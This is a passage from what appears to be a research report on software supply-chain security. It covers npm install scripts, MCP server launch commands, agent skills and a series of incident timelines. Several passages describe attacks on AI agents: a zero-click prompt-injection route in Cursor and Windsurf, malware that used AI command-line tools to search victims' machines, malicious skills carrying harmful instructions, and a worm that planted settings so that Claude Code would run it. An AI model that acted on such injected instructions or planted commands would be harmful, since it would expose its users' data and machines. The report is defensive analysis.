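A host starts a local MCP server by running a command, often one stored in a configuration file. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in 2026 by OX Security, a company that sells security software, calls this a design flaw because any command will run, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. The user then sees an error message, but only after the command has run.

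OX reported the problem to Anthropic and to many companies that build on MCP. They usually answered that the software was behaving as designed, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. Anthropic kept the mechanism and changed its security guidance to recommend caution.

Anthropic's position is reasonable when users write their own configuration. The mechanism exists to start programs, and a person who can edit the file can usually start programs on that computer anyway. Dangerous commands would also be hard to filter out, because the host can't be sure what a command will do without running it. Ordinary launchers such as `npx` can run almost any code, and blocking them would stop many legitimate servers. One of MCP's designers expressed this general view in 2025 when discussing login for local servers: "you run locally and you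 can do whatever you want anyway".

The argument fails when the command comes from somebody else, who may have no right to run anything on the machine. This can happen when a product accepts the command from a web form or a registry, or lets an agent edit the configuration after reading a stranger's text. OX says it confirmed a prompt injection route that required no click from the user in two code editors, Cursor and Windsurf. Companies accepted more than 30 of its reports, and the work led to patches for more than ten serious vulnerabilities.

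A warning in the documentation is unlikely to be enough when so many teams make the same mistake. Carlini and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about Chrome extensions in 2012, after finding that developers often ignored simple safety practices.

The patched vulnerabilities are much more convincing evidence of the danger than OX's estimate, because other companies examined those reports and acted on them. OX says the design exposed more than 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers to "complete takeover". But a single project can account for thousands of downloads, since reinstalling a software kit ten times a day adds 3,650 in a year, and many projects never accept a launch command from a stranger.

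OX's tests succeeded on other installations but not on GitHub's own. This supports Anthropic's view that a careful developer can use the existing mechanism safely. It also supports OX's view that safeguards are practical, in which case the official software kits could include them by default.

OX proposed several remedies, including a sandbox for commands and a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to turn on deliberately. MCP sets rules for messages, so it can't confine a program by itself, but the official kits could refuse to start an unfamiliar command unless the developer changed a setting. Some developers would change it just to make their product work, as McCarty predicted people would do with npm's approvals. The rest would be protected without reading the guidance, and a reviewer could see from the code who had turned the protection off. The July 2026 changelog doesn't list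 this change.

Anthropic's response closely resembles npm's answer to Saccone in 2016. npm also said that the behavior was intended, the feature was too useful to disable, and worried users could protect themselves. Soria Parra made the comparison himself in March 2026, telling Stack Overflow that local MCP servers have "the exact problem" of any package registry. He said a downloaded npm package can usually do anything, and suggested that companies keep a list of trusted servers and check that the files on employees' machines match it. Four months later, npm stopped running install scripts by default, so its 2016 answer is now a weaker precedent for Anthropic's.

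MCP's default is still easier to defend than npm's was. Someone who adds a local server normally names the program to run, whereas npm ran scripts from packages the developer had never heard of. But MCP's default is harder to change, because MCP's maintainers control only the standard and the official kits, and other companies write most of the hosts.

### Skills spread before they had a version number

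*Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers developed skills while working on Claude Code. The agent had good general knowledge but often didn't know a particular business's procedures. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, and within weeks developers had published thousands on GitHub and written software to load them into rival agents.

By December, OpenAI was using the same format. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* reported that a developer, Elias Judin, had found folders in OpenAI's software with the same file names and layout. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on December 18. The same update let administrators on its business plans manage their organization's skills from one place, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This central control arrived within about two months of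 the launch, but it applied only to Anthropic's products, not to the other agents that could load the same folders.

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic gave the skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. By then, more than 70 agent platforms supported skills, and people had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still an item on a proposed roadmap.

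The roadmap also called for numbered releases. Patrick Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* that the specification had carried no version number until then. Without version numbers, a safety rule is harder to introduce. If a future version required each skill to list the websites it contacts, an agent would need a way to tell an old skill from a new one that was breaking the rule. MCP has dated its versions since the beginning, so clients and servers can check which rules the other follows.

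Skills had only a handful of users for a few weeks at most, a shorter period than npm's registry had, and Anthropic had already watched MCP spread across the industry within months. The format's simplicity helps explain why skills spread so quickly, but it also gives the standard's designers few places to add protection. An MCP server and a host exchange messages, and either can refuse to continue if the other breaks a rule. Skills don't involve this kind of exchange, so any limit on what a skill can do has to come from the agent that loads it or the computer where it runs.

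### What the foundation changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others. Anthropic contributed MCP at the start. The foundation reports that it had ten projects by October 2026, up from three (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

In April 2025, MCP's designers told Latent Space that they were wary of a formal standards body because it might slow them down in a fast-moving field, and they wanted to avoid "death by committee". They added that people at other companies could already approve changes to parts of the project. MCP had a formal governance structure by its November 2025 version, before any foundation owned it.

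The donation therefore changed who owned MCP much more than who ran it. Soria Parra said that Anthropic had still held the trademarks and logos, and that other companies had seen owners of open-source projects restrict access later. With the foundation as owner, Anthropic could no longer do that. But in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic promised that the governance model would "remain unchanged", and Soria Parra confirmed three months later that little had changed. Maintainers still decide which proposals to accept. They come from several companies but take part as individuals. Cooper, for example, described meeting with Soria Parra rather than with Anthropic.

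Anthropic had been deciding alone how the skills format would develop. In *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, Angie Jones says that a technical steering committee from several companies will now guide it. Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag lead the engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere who maintain the standard, and a formal process for proposals is planned.

Shared control could help with the coordination problem in Arthur's model, because maintainers from several companies can adopt a safer but less convenient rule together. It could also make a safety change harder to pass, since more people have to agree and some of them work for companies that would have to rebuild their products.

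It is also harder to tell who is responsible for safety. OX addressed its complaint to Anthropic, although the foundation had owned MCP since December 2025. Within the project, safety work is spread among several groups. Under the charter of one MCP interest group that discusses login, the maintainers decide which proposals to accept, other teams judge whether a server is trustworthy, and each host decides how its own users log in.

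## Surveys and interviews with the people who build and maintain the tools

npm's staff and MCP's designers left written reasons for their choices, but most of the code that agents download comes from people who left none. These are maintainers, who decide what goes into a package and publish its new versions. Researchers have surveyed them several times since 2020 to learn who pays them, how much time they give to security, and why they use some protections and ignore others.

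### Pay and time

The Linux Foundation and a Harvard laboratory jointly ran the *FOSS Contributor Survey 2020*, a survey of contributors to free and open-source software (FOSS). The researchers received 1,866 responses and analyzed 1,196, of which 603 were complete (Nagle, Wheeler and colleagues, 2020, *FOSSコントリビューター 調査レポート (2020年度版)*, the Japanese edition of the full report). They emailed contributors to the most widely used projects but also published an open invitation, so nobody knows how many people saw the survey and ignored it.

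Of the 577 people who answered the question about pay, 48.7% received money from their employer for open-source work and 2.95% received it from someone else. The share with any pay varied by country, from 15 of 20 people in the Netherlands to 3 of 19 in India, and was 63.8% among the 174 Americans, the largest group. These figures count people rather than projects, so a programmer counted as paid for work on a database may also maintain a small date package for free. One group of 215 maintainers and core developers contributed to an average of 2.13 projects for pay and 1.2 without pay.

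According to the Linux Foundation (2020), survey respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their open-source time on security, but the report's Japanese translators noticed that its appendix gives 2.83%. Either figure comes to about 15 minutes a week for someone who contributes ten hours, the median among respondents with more than ten years' experience.

The wording of the question probably led developers to report less time spent on security. *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (Cloutier, 2021) quotes the English phrase as "responding to security issues". A developer who adds a check for malicious input while writing a feature would probably count that time as new code.

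Respondents wanted to spend hardly any more time on security than they already did. In written comments, some called it a dreary chore that they would rather leave to lawyers and people who love procedure. They preferred outside help, such as ready-made fixes, free audits and easier ways to add security tools to their automated tests. Nagle and colleagues doubted that paying contributors to focus on security would change much, except perhaps in small, short-staffed projects. Pay ranked near the bottom of stated motives, even among paid contributors. That ranking may understate its importance, because three quarters of respondents already had full-time jobs and some may have preferred to say they were motivated by a love of learning.

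Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of businesses that used their packages, ran its own surveys and had a commercial interest in the results. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* (Grams, 2024) reports that more than 400 maintainers answered the 2024 survey, but gives no response rate. Asked to choose among four descriptions of themselves, 60% of respondents said they were unpaid hobbyists, including 44% of respondents who would have appreciated pay and 16% who didn't want it. Another 24% earned some of their income from maintaining projects, and 12% earned most or all of it. The 2023 survey also found that 60% were unpaid.

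The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so they don't show that paid work declined after 2020. Nagle and colleagues asked contributors of all kinds whether anyone paid them for open-source work, while Tidelift asked maintainers to pick a label. A salaried engineer who maintains a package in the evenings could reasonably count as paid in one survey and as an unpaid hobbyist in the other. Newer surveys don't always reach the same people. For example, the Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) covers more than 700 responses from organizations that use open-source software, so it can't update the figures on maintainers' pay.

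Tidelift's respondents said they spent 11% of their time on security in 2024, up from 4% in 2021. Grams (2024), in *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security*, acknowledges that a change in the list of activities may explain part of the increase. The 11% isn't comparable with the 2.27% from 2020 because Tidelift defined security work broadly, to include scanning code, dealing with insecure dependencies and following recommended practices.

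Paid maintainers spent 13% of their time on security, and unpaid maintainers spent 10%. The difference in hours could be much larger. A professional who works 40 hours a week on a project would spend just over five hours on security at that rate, while a hobbyist who works five hours a week would spend half an hour.

### Packages with one maintainer

In Tidelift's 2024 survey, 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones, which implies that nearly half of the respondents had no co-maintainer. BriefGlance's *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2026) reports that a similar share of npm packages with more than a million downloads a month have only one maintainer, but it is a news summary of another organization's report, which is weaker evidence than a count from the registry itself.

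Someone who works alone has no colleague to check a change before publishing it. SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, treats having several maintainers as good practice. But version 1.0 dropped a requirement for two people to review every change, Grams reports, because so many projects have only one maintainer.

Tidelift's results also appeared in *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior*, which reports that 53% of paid maintainers had several people review code, compared with 27% of unpaid ones. But a person working alone can't easily arrange several reviewers. If no solo maintainer did so, the rates among maintainers with at least one colleague would be about 72% for paid and 69% for unpaid. On that assumption, having colleagues explains nearly all of the difference. Pay might still help maintainers recruit colleagues, but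 Grams points out that larger projects may attract both money and people.

Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of maintainers had quit one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. They most often blamed competing demands from work and life (54%), while 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile. When a lone maintainer quits, the package usually stays in the registry, and programs that depend on it keep downloading it.

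### Why maintainers adopt or skip protections

For *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026) emailed 1,000 npm developers during 2025 and received 130 replies, 75 of them usable. Sixty of the 75 said they used two-factor login for their npm accounts, although npm already required maintainers of its most popular packages to do so. Only 29 reviewed code for security before publishing, and 14 never updated or checked their dependencies for security problems.

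The respondents ranked supply-chain attacks as the most serious threat to npm packages, and when the researchers asked about other threats, some named install scripts that run automatically. The most common obstacle was lack of time, which 49 of the 75 respondents mentioned. Thirty-five complained that security scanners raise too many false alarms, which take up more of their time.

With so few replies, the results are weak evidence about npm developers as a whole. The share of the original 1,000 who use two-factor login could be anywhere from 6% to 98.5%, depending on what the other 925 people do. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but people who care about security are probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it.

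Respondents may also give the answer that sounds responsible. In Peruma's survey, 58 of 75 developers called security important or extremely important, but only 24 considered their own packages very secure. GitHub's *Seven years of open source* describes a 2024 survey with 8,400 responses from visitors to open-source projects. In that survey, 82% said that secure design practices were important when they adopted software, which is an easy statement to agree with. Questions about actual behavior are more useful, but Peruma and colleagues still relied on self-reports.

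*A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 80 maintainers who had already dealt with a security flaw and interviewed 22 of them. The researchers recruited through GitHub's public vulnerability database, from a pool of up to 1,920 projects. They asked maintainers to list their reasons for not using GitHub's security features instead of choosing from a menu. The main reasons were that maintainers didn't know about the features, found them hard to set up or use, or thought them unnecessary. Some ignored vulnerability reports altogether, even after an earlier flaw in their own project.

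Software signing lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it. Older signing tools require developers to create a secret key and keep it safe for years. Sigstore, a newer system, has them log in with an existing account, such as one from GitHub or Google, then issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that Sigstore made managing keys much less of a burden. The remaining obstacles were fitting Sigstore into existing systems, privacy concerns, and the practitioners' own organizations.

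Kalu and colleagues recruited their first six participants through one researcher's contacts among conference organizers who also helped run another supply-chain security project. The other 11 came through recommendations and further contacts. These people could explain the practical problems of signing in detail, but they were far more interested in it than a typical package author. A volunteer who has never considered signing might give a simpler reason for not signing, such as not having heard of Sigstore.

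There is less evidence on why people resist two-factor login. Peruma and colleagues counted the people who used it but didn't ask the other 15 their reasons for not using it.

The answers only partly support Anderson's theory of misplaced costs. A maintainer who has no time for security may be leaving the losses to users. But one who doesn't know that a protection exists, or can't get it to work, might accept it if the platform turned it on. Platforms can therefore make some progress without changing who bears the losses, if the protection doesn't produce many false alarms.

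### The people who build and choose connectors

For *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues interviewed 20 people at eight internet and financial companies. Most were architects and developers who built or ran MCP systems, and four were business analysts who used them. About 80% of the interviewees at internet companies named prompt injection and agents exceeding their permissions as the main security risks.

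Their defenses lagged behind their worries. Only 30% of teams could set detailed permissions for individual functions, and most distinguished only between administrators and ordinary users. Active defenses, such as software that scans for injected instructions, were reported by 20% of participants. One participant said existing measures relied mainly on "passive permission control". With only 20 participants, each person accounts for five percentage points, so the gap between worry and protection is better established than the exact figures.

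The financial companies avoided outside connections, and their staff reported almost no risk of leaks or outside attacks. The staff may be overconfident, because an internal database can still contain text that customers typed, as in the invoice example.

When Chen and colleagues asked what should improve, participants mainly asked for common standards, simpler ways to add tools, and automatic help with finding faults. They also wanted better security, but their security requests varied by industry. These priorities resemble those of npm's founder, who also worked first on making code easier to share. The sample may exaggerate the resemblance, because Chen and colleagues recruited people who already used MCP. A company that had rejected it as too dangerous would not have taken part.

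Users may assume that someone else has checked MCP servers for security. In a user study in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), participants were generally unfamiliar with the new kinds of attack that agents make possible, and 80% thought the platforms that list MCP servers should act as security gatekeepers. The researchers also tested such platforms and found that the platforms often couldn't audit new servers thoroughly. If users are less careful because they expect an audit, a listing on a well-known platform could leave them worse off than no listing.

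The people most exposed to harm rarely appear in these studies. Chen and colleagues interviewed staff who use connectors at work, but not the customers whose records the connectors can reach. Those customers would be hard to survey because most have no way of knowing which packages or connectors a company uses. Anderson's theory depends on comparing their losses with what protection would cost the tool's owner, and interviews with developers can provide information only about the owner's costs.

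### Who pays for the registries

In September 2025, several registry operators signed the Eclipse Foundation's open letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). The signatories included the organizations behind PyPI, Rust's crates.io, Java's Maven Central and Open VSX, a registry of editor extensions. Companies pay for some registries (GitHub for npm, Sonatype for Maven Central), and nonprofit foundations run others on grants, donations and sponsorships. The signatories wrote that in either case a few organizations bear most of the cost, while most large commercial users contribute nothing.

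The letter's signers complained that companies' automated systems often download the same files repeatedly instead of keeping a copy, and that AI agents were adding to the waste. They suggested charging heavy users for faster or more reliable service, selling usage statistics, and forming partnerships in which companies pay in proportion to their use, while keeping access free for individuals. The letter was an appeal for money by people who needed it, and it included no financial accounts for any registry.

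A follow-up, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), put the combined cost of data delivery, equipment and labor at "millions of dollars per year". It projected that the registries would serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour. If the total cost were $10 million a year, a million downloads would cost $1, and the share for a company that made a billion downloads a year would be $1,000.

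That average obscures how much work new packages can create. Serving another copy of a popular package costs almost nothing, but somebody may have to investigate a suspicious new one. PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025 and was adding nearly 900 a day in 2026, a rate of about 330,000 a year. Checking each new package for just ten minutes would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 people working eight-hour shifts seven days a week. This doesn't include new versions of existing packages, which supply-chain attackers also use.

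OpenSSF attributes much of the recent pressure to AI, which helps both honest developers and attackers produce packages faster. The growth in the number of packages on PyPI is better evidence of a change than the download totals. The Rust Foundation puts 2025 downloads at close to 10 trillion, so OpenSSF's forecast of more than 10 trillion for 2026 doesn't by itself show rapid growth.

OpenSSF says small paid teams and unpaid volunteers do this work, but it doesn't give staff numbers for individual registries. Donors often pay for the security jobs, as Amazon did at PyPI. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, has funded security staff, development and audits at registries since 2022. The operators wrote in their letter that time-limited funding makes it hard to plan ahead or invest in security before something goes wrong.

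Lack of money is therefore a plausible reason for slow progress at PyPI. It explains npm's delay over install scripts less well, because Microsoft funded npm for the last six years of that delay, and the developers of rival installers, backed by far smaller companies or by none, acted sooner.

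## Incident reports

After a serious failure, the people who run a tool often publish a timeline. These timelines are the best evidence of who noticed the problem, how long that took and what the owner changed afterwards. npm's quickest reform followed an incident that was not an attack.

### Left-pad and a rule that changed in a week

npm used to let authors delete a package at any time, which was handy for anyone who had published a mistake. On March 22, 2016, Azer Koçulu, who had just lost a dispute over the name of one of his packages, deleted it along with 272 others, including left-pad. npm was soon recording hundreds of failed installations a minute. Another programmer published a replacement within ten minutes, but many projects asked for the exact version that had disappeared, so npm restored it from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours and affected many thousands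 of projects.

About a week later, npm announced its 24-hour limit on deletion. To remove anything older, authors had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if the removal would break other people's installations. If an author removed every version of a package, npm would put a placeholder under its name to stop strangers from publishing malware there. npm admitted that it "already should have been prepared" for the danger.

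This speed fits Anderson's theory, because the failures damaged trust in npm, while the new limit inconvenienced only the few authors who wanted to delete old code. It fits the theory of unnoticed infrastructure equally well, since thousands of people discovered that they depended on left-pad when it broke.

In May 2026, ten years after npm restricted the deletion of packages, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites. npm had revised its policy in 2020 but still blocked the deletion of packages that others depended on. According to devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem*, this kept the maintainers from deleting the malware immediately, and people could still download it for hours.

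### Attackers with a maintainer's powers

On July 12, 2018, an attacker got into the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes. The maintainer had reused a password and hadn't turned on two-factor login, according to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018). The attacker published a version of a package called eslint-scope with an install script that tried to steal the user's npm login token. A user reported it after 37 minutes, and npm removed it after just under two hours.

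npm's *Incident report* (2018) estimated that the attacker could have obtained tokens for about 4,500 accounts, but npm found no evidence that anyone had used them. It canceled every older token, so all its users had to log in again. Luck also limited the damage. The malware failed if the file holding the token contained more than one line, npm explained in *Community questions following the eslint security incident*.

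The attack resembled the first half of Saccone's worm, in which an install script becomes able to publish from a victim's account. npm still left install scripts enabled, again arguing that attackers would otherwise move their code into the package itself.

A second attack that year supported npm's argument. Dominic Tarr had written event-stream, a package for handling data, and no longer used it. He gave publishing rights to a stranger who seemed to want to help. He defended himself in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), writing that sharing these rights had been common since npm's early days and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package".

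On September 9, 2018, the new maintainer of event-stream added a dependency. One version of it contained hidden code that took effect only when developers at Copay, a bitcoin wallet, built their app, so blocking install scripts wouldn't have prevented the attack. The altered app stole the keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

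A strange dependency in the npm package event-stream went unreported for 72 days. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* credits a user, Ayrton Sparling, with reporting it on November 20. npm's security team heard about it on November 26, removed the malicious code and took over the package. The team announced no new rule in its report about giving packages to strangers.

Browser extensions have a similar weakness, because Chrome installs their updates silently. Cyberhaven, which sells software for preventing data leaks, had an extension with about 400,000 users. By the company's account, an employee fell for a phishing email on December 24, 2024, and gave an attacker permission to publish updates. The attacker's version was available for about a day before Cyberhaven's staff noticed it, and they removed it from the store within an hour. Researchers then linked more than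 30 other extensions to similar attacks, some of which had begun months earlier. Google later let developers require that each update be signed with their own key.

### From one stolen token to hundreds of packages

Many projects now publish through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated procedures to test code and release new versions. On August 21, 2025, the developers of Nx, a tool for building large software projects, introduced a flaw in one of these procedures. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that a researcher, Adnan Khan, described the flaw publicly about six hours later. The developers tried to undo the change the next day, but the flawed procedure remained accessible. An attacker used it to steal a publishing token on August 24 and released malicious packages on August 26. The first report on GitHub came about two hours later.

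*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) calls the Nx s1ngularity attack the first documented case of malware that used AI command-line tools to search victims' machines and send out what it found. If a victim has already given a coding agent access to their files, an attacker may not need to write a search program. *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* (CNCF TAG Security) reports that the stolen data ended up in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories.

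Nx reported in *S1ngularity* that it now requires manual approval of every release and uses trusted publishing. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a project's build service, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential. The project therefore has no long-lived token to steal.

Less than three weeks after the Nx attack, a worm called Shai-Hulud, much like the one Saccone had warned about, reached npm. It used install scripts to steal credentials, then published infected versions of its victims' own packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says the company was notified on September 14, 2025. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that matched known signs of the worm.

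npm had argued in 2016 that a worm would set off its alarms. GitHub's wording suggests that someone else raised the alarm, and the worm infected hundreds of packages before GitHub contained it. GitHub then announced that it would restrict publishing to two-factor login, tokens that last seven days, and trusted publishing. It had previously hoped that developers would adopt trusted publishing at their own pace.

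Attackers got around trusted publishing the following spring. In the TanStack attack, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They stole a short-lived credential from the build machine while it was running, according to Trent's *The Developer Is the New Perimeter* (2026). Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes. In June, attackers published more than 286 malicious versions of 57 packages from Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert.

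On August 4, 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a widely used package for storing data. The attacker added malware to Wray's code and let his projects' release system publish it. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, Likhith (2026) counted 11 infected packages from Wray's projects and 433 more that the worm infected with other victims' credentials, all in under four hours. The first public alarm came 43 minutes after the release of the infected keyv. Wray's packages carried genuine certificates of origin, which show what code the release system used but not whether the maintainer approved it.

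npm 12 had come out 27 days earlier, on July 8, as Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. The worm still relied on install scripts, which older versions of npm run without asking. It also planted settings files that made Visual Studio Code or Claude Code start the malware when a developer opened an infected project. npm's new default offers no protection against that, because opening a project doesn't involve npm.

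The attacks continued in September, when the security company Aikido found a known worm in four new npm releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). Trent reports that in October another variant of the worm got into Tensorlake, a package that gives AI agents an isolated place to run code. Automated scanners flagged that release within minutes.

### Connectors and skills

Asana, which makes project management software, had an MCP failure that involved no attacker. On May 1, 2025, it launched an MCP server that let customers query their project data through an AI application. On June 4, Asana's staff found a bug that could have shown one organization's data to users at another. The company told about 1,000 customers that they might be affected and kept the server offline until June 17.

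A login system can identify who is asking for a record, but the company's own code has to check whether that person may see it. Asana fixed its server and had customers reconnect. Because the error was in Asana's code, a change to MCP's rules might not have prevented it.

Three months later, the security company Koi reported the first known malicious MCP server, an npm package called postmark-mcp. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email service that had no connection to the package. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16, released on September 17, 2025, secretly copied every email to the developer. Anyone whose configuration fetched the latest version would have received the change without choosing it, an example of silent drift.

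Koi found the change after about a week. It estimated that about 300 organizations were using the server, based on roughly 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess at how many of those represented real use. The developer then deleted the package, but this didn't affect copies people had already installed. The incident did not lead to a new MCP rule about updates.

Skills attracted attackers even sooner. In early February 2026, Koi reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public store for users of the agent OpenClaw. Most had appeared within the previous week. Many included instructions to install an extra program first, and that program stole passwords. OpenClaw's developers arranged for uploaded skills to be scanned for malware, but *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further cases that June, including two that stole data from Macs.

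In a campaign on another store, Vercel's skills.sh, attackers copied existing skills under similar names and added harmful instructions only after people had installed the copies many times. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of these skills had 1.7 million installations. Zenity Labs, which found the campaign, cautioned that the figure didn't count unique users and said it couldn't tell how many people the attackers had robbed. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but users still had to delete their own copies.

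### How publicity and vendors shape the evidence

These cases are a poor sample of all failures because famous incidents overrepresent attacks that frighten large companies. In Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025), Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said that similar attacks had happened "almost every week" before Shai-Hulud. He said people took Shai-Hulud more seriously because it stole the credentials that companies use to run their systems, whereas earlier attacks had targeted cryptocurrency.

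Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection. These companies often find the malware first and publish useful technical details, but they gain customers when an attack looks large. Likhith's report on the August worm, for example, appears on the website of his employer, StepSecurity, with an invitation to check for infected packages using a free account.

The reported size of that worm's outbreak depends heavily on whether packages or versions are counted. Likhith counted 444 packages but 2,212 versions, because the worm republished many old versions of the same package. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, reported more than 1,300 versions. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave the same number for packages, about three times Likhith's package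 count.

A government's figure may rely on vendors' figures. In its 2025 alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Shai-Hulud had infected over 500 packages and cited two security companies. GitHub's statement that it removed more than 500 packages is better evidence, because GitHub runs the registry and was reporting its own action.

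Download totals are even easier to misread. keyv had about 154 million downloads a week, but its infected version was the default for only about 100 minutes. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 1.5 million would have happened in that time. Many of those would have been older, safe versions, since projects don't normally move to a new major version automatically. The totals for keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache add up to about 451 million, but that sum can count a single installation three times, because file-entry-cache uses flat-cache, which uses keyv.

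Even a correct download count may be a poor measure of harm. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* roughly estimated more than 12 million downloads of the compromised package, but the theft could affect only Copay customers with large balances.

First-hand accounts can also be wrong. Copay initially said it had released no infected app, then confirmed that several versions contained the malicious code. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and was a victim of the TanStack attack, supported its account more carefully. In its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company said the attackers had got no further than its GitHub environment, and that it had hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit.

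The reported length of an incident depends on which events an investigator counts as its start and end. Nx said the attackers published malicious packages for four hours, while Kurmi said the packages were available for just over five. OSV's *MAL-2025-41443*, a public advisory, shows that two of the less prominent packages stayed up for almost twelve hours.

Later summaries can also get the cause wrong. *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025) describes event-stream as an earlier attack through install scripts. According to npm's more detailed account, the code took effect when Copay built its app. Counting event-stream as an install-script attack would therefore overestimate how much npm 12 could have prevented.

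The most serious gap in the incident reports is the attacks that nobody has found. People traced event-stream's hidden code after it caused an odd warning in another program. In the TanStack attack, the malware made the project's own tests fail, which the maintainers considered lucky. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer. Worms are also hard to miss because they publish hundreds of packages. Quiet thefts therefore probably take longer to discover than the known cases did.

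### Whether the intervals are getting shorter

The table measures each interval from the tool's launch. The entries for MCP and skills are in months because both are so new.

| Tool and launch | First public warning | First large attack | Changed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm install scripts, early 2010 | About 6 years | About 15 years | About 16 years |
| MCP, November 2024 | At launch | First reported malicious server after 10 months, though much smaller than npm's worm | Optional login after 4 months; local servers still ran without a required sandbox after 20 |
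| Skills, October 2025 | At launch | About 4 months, on ClawHub | Stores added checks; security guidance was still only planned after 12 months |

The apparent drop from years to months depends on how each column is defined. The 15-year interval for install scripts ends with Shai-Hulud, but it would be only about eight years if the theft of eslint-scope tokens counted as a large attack. A stricter definition would exclude postmark-mcp, which had an estimated few hundred users, and leave MCP without a large attack in the table.

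The warnings aren't quite comparable either. The delay for install scripts is measured up to 2016, when CERT/CC published Saccone's findings. For MCP and skills, it is measured up to the safety advice that the makers published at launch. npm's developers may have known about the danger just as early without publishing a warning, so the change may be in how openly companies discuss risks.

The age of the tools creates a stronger bias. In December 2026 MCP was about two years old and skills were 14 months old, so neither could have a 15-year interval. The same table made for npm in early 2012 would also have had no interval longer than two years. Some of today's agent tools may go many years without a large attack, but the table can't include those long intervals yet.

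Choosing tools because something went wrong makes the bias worse. If a new tool has a 1 in 15 chance of its first large attack in any given year, roughly matching npm's experience, its chance in the first six months is about 1 in 30. Among 30 such tools, on average one will have a large attack within six months, even though the risk hasn't changed. That tool gets press coverage and a place in the table, while the other 29 are easy to forget.

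Still, there are good reasons to think attackers now reach new tools sooner. A thief who has spent years imitating popular npm packages can do the same in a skill store. postmark-mcp was an npm package, so its developer needed no new way to distribute it. According to Trent, the group behind the TanStack attack published its worm's source code in May 2026, and copycats soon followed. Copying was also quick in 2018, when npm found an imitation of the eslint-scope malware the next day, but the imitations got almost no downloads.

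Tools also spread faster than they used to. npm took almost four years to reach about a million active users, while developers published a million skills in about one year. If attackers wait until a tool has enough users to be worth attacking, faster growth would bring attacks sooner after release even if attackers had learned nothing. It would be fairer to compare attacks at the same number of users than at the same age, but the figures for registries and skill stores measure different things.

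Researchers also look for attacks sooner now, which shortens the time to the first report but not necessarily the time to the first attack. Few people would have searched npm for malware when it was four months old. Several companies now scan new agent tools as a business, and can find small attacks that might once have gone unrecorded.

The time taken to notice attacks on npm shows no clear trend. People reported the attack on eslint-scope after 37 minutes in 2018, on Nx after about two hours in 2025, on TanStack after 20 to 26 minutes in 2026, and on keyv after 43 minutes that August. But attackers can now do far more damage in 40 minutes than they could in 2018. The keyv worm was already spreading through other people's accounts when people first raised the alarm.

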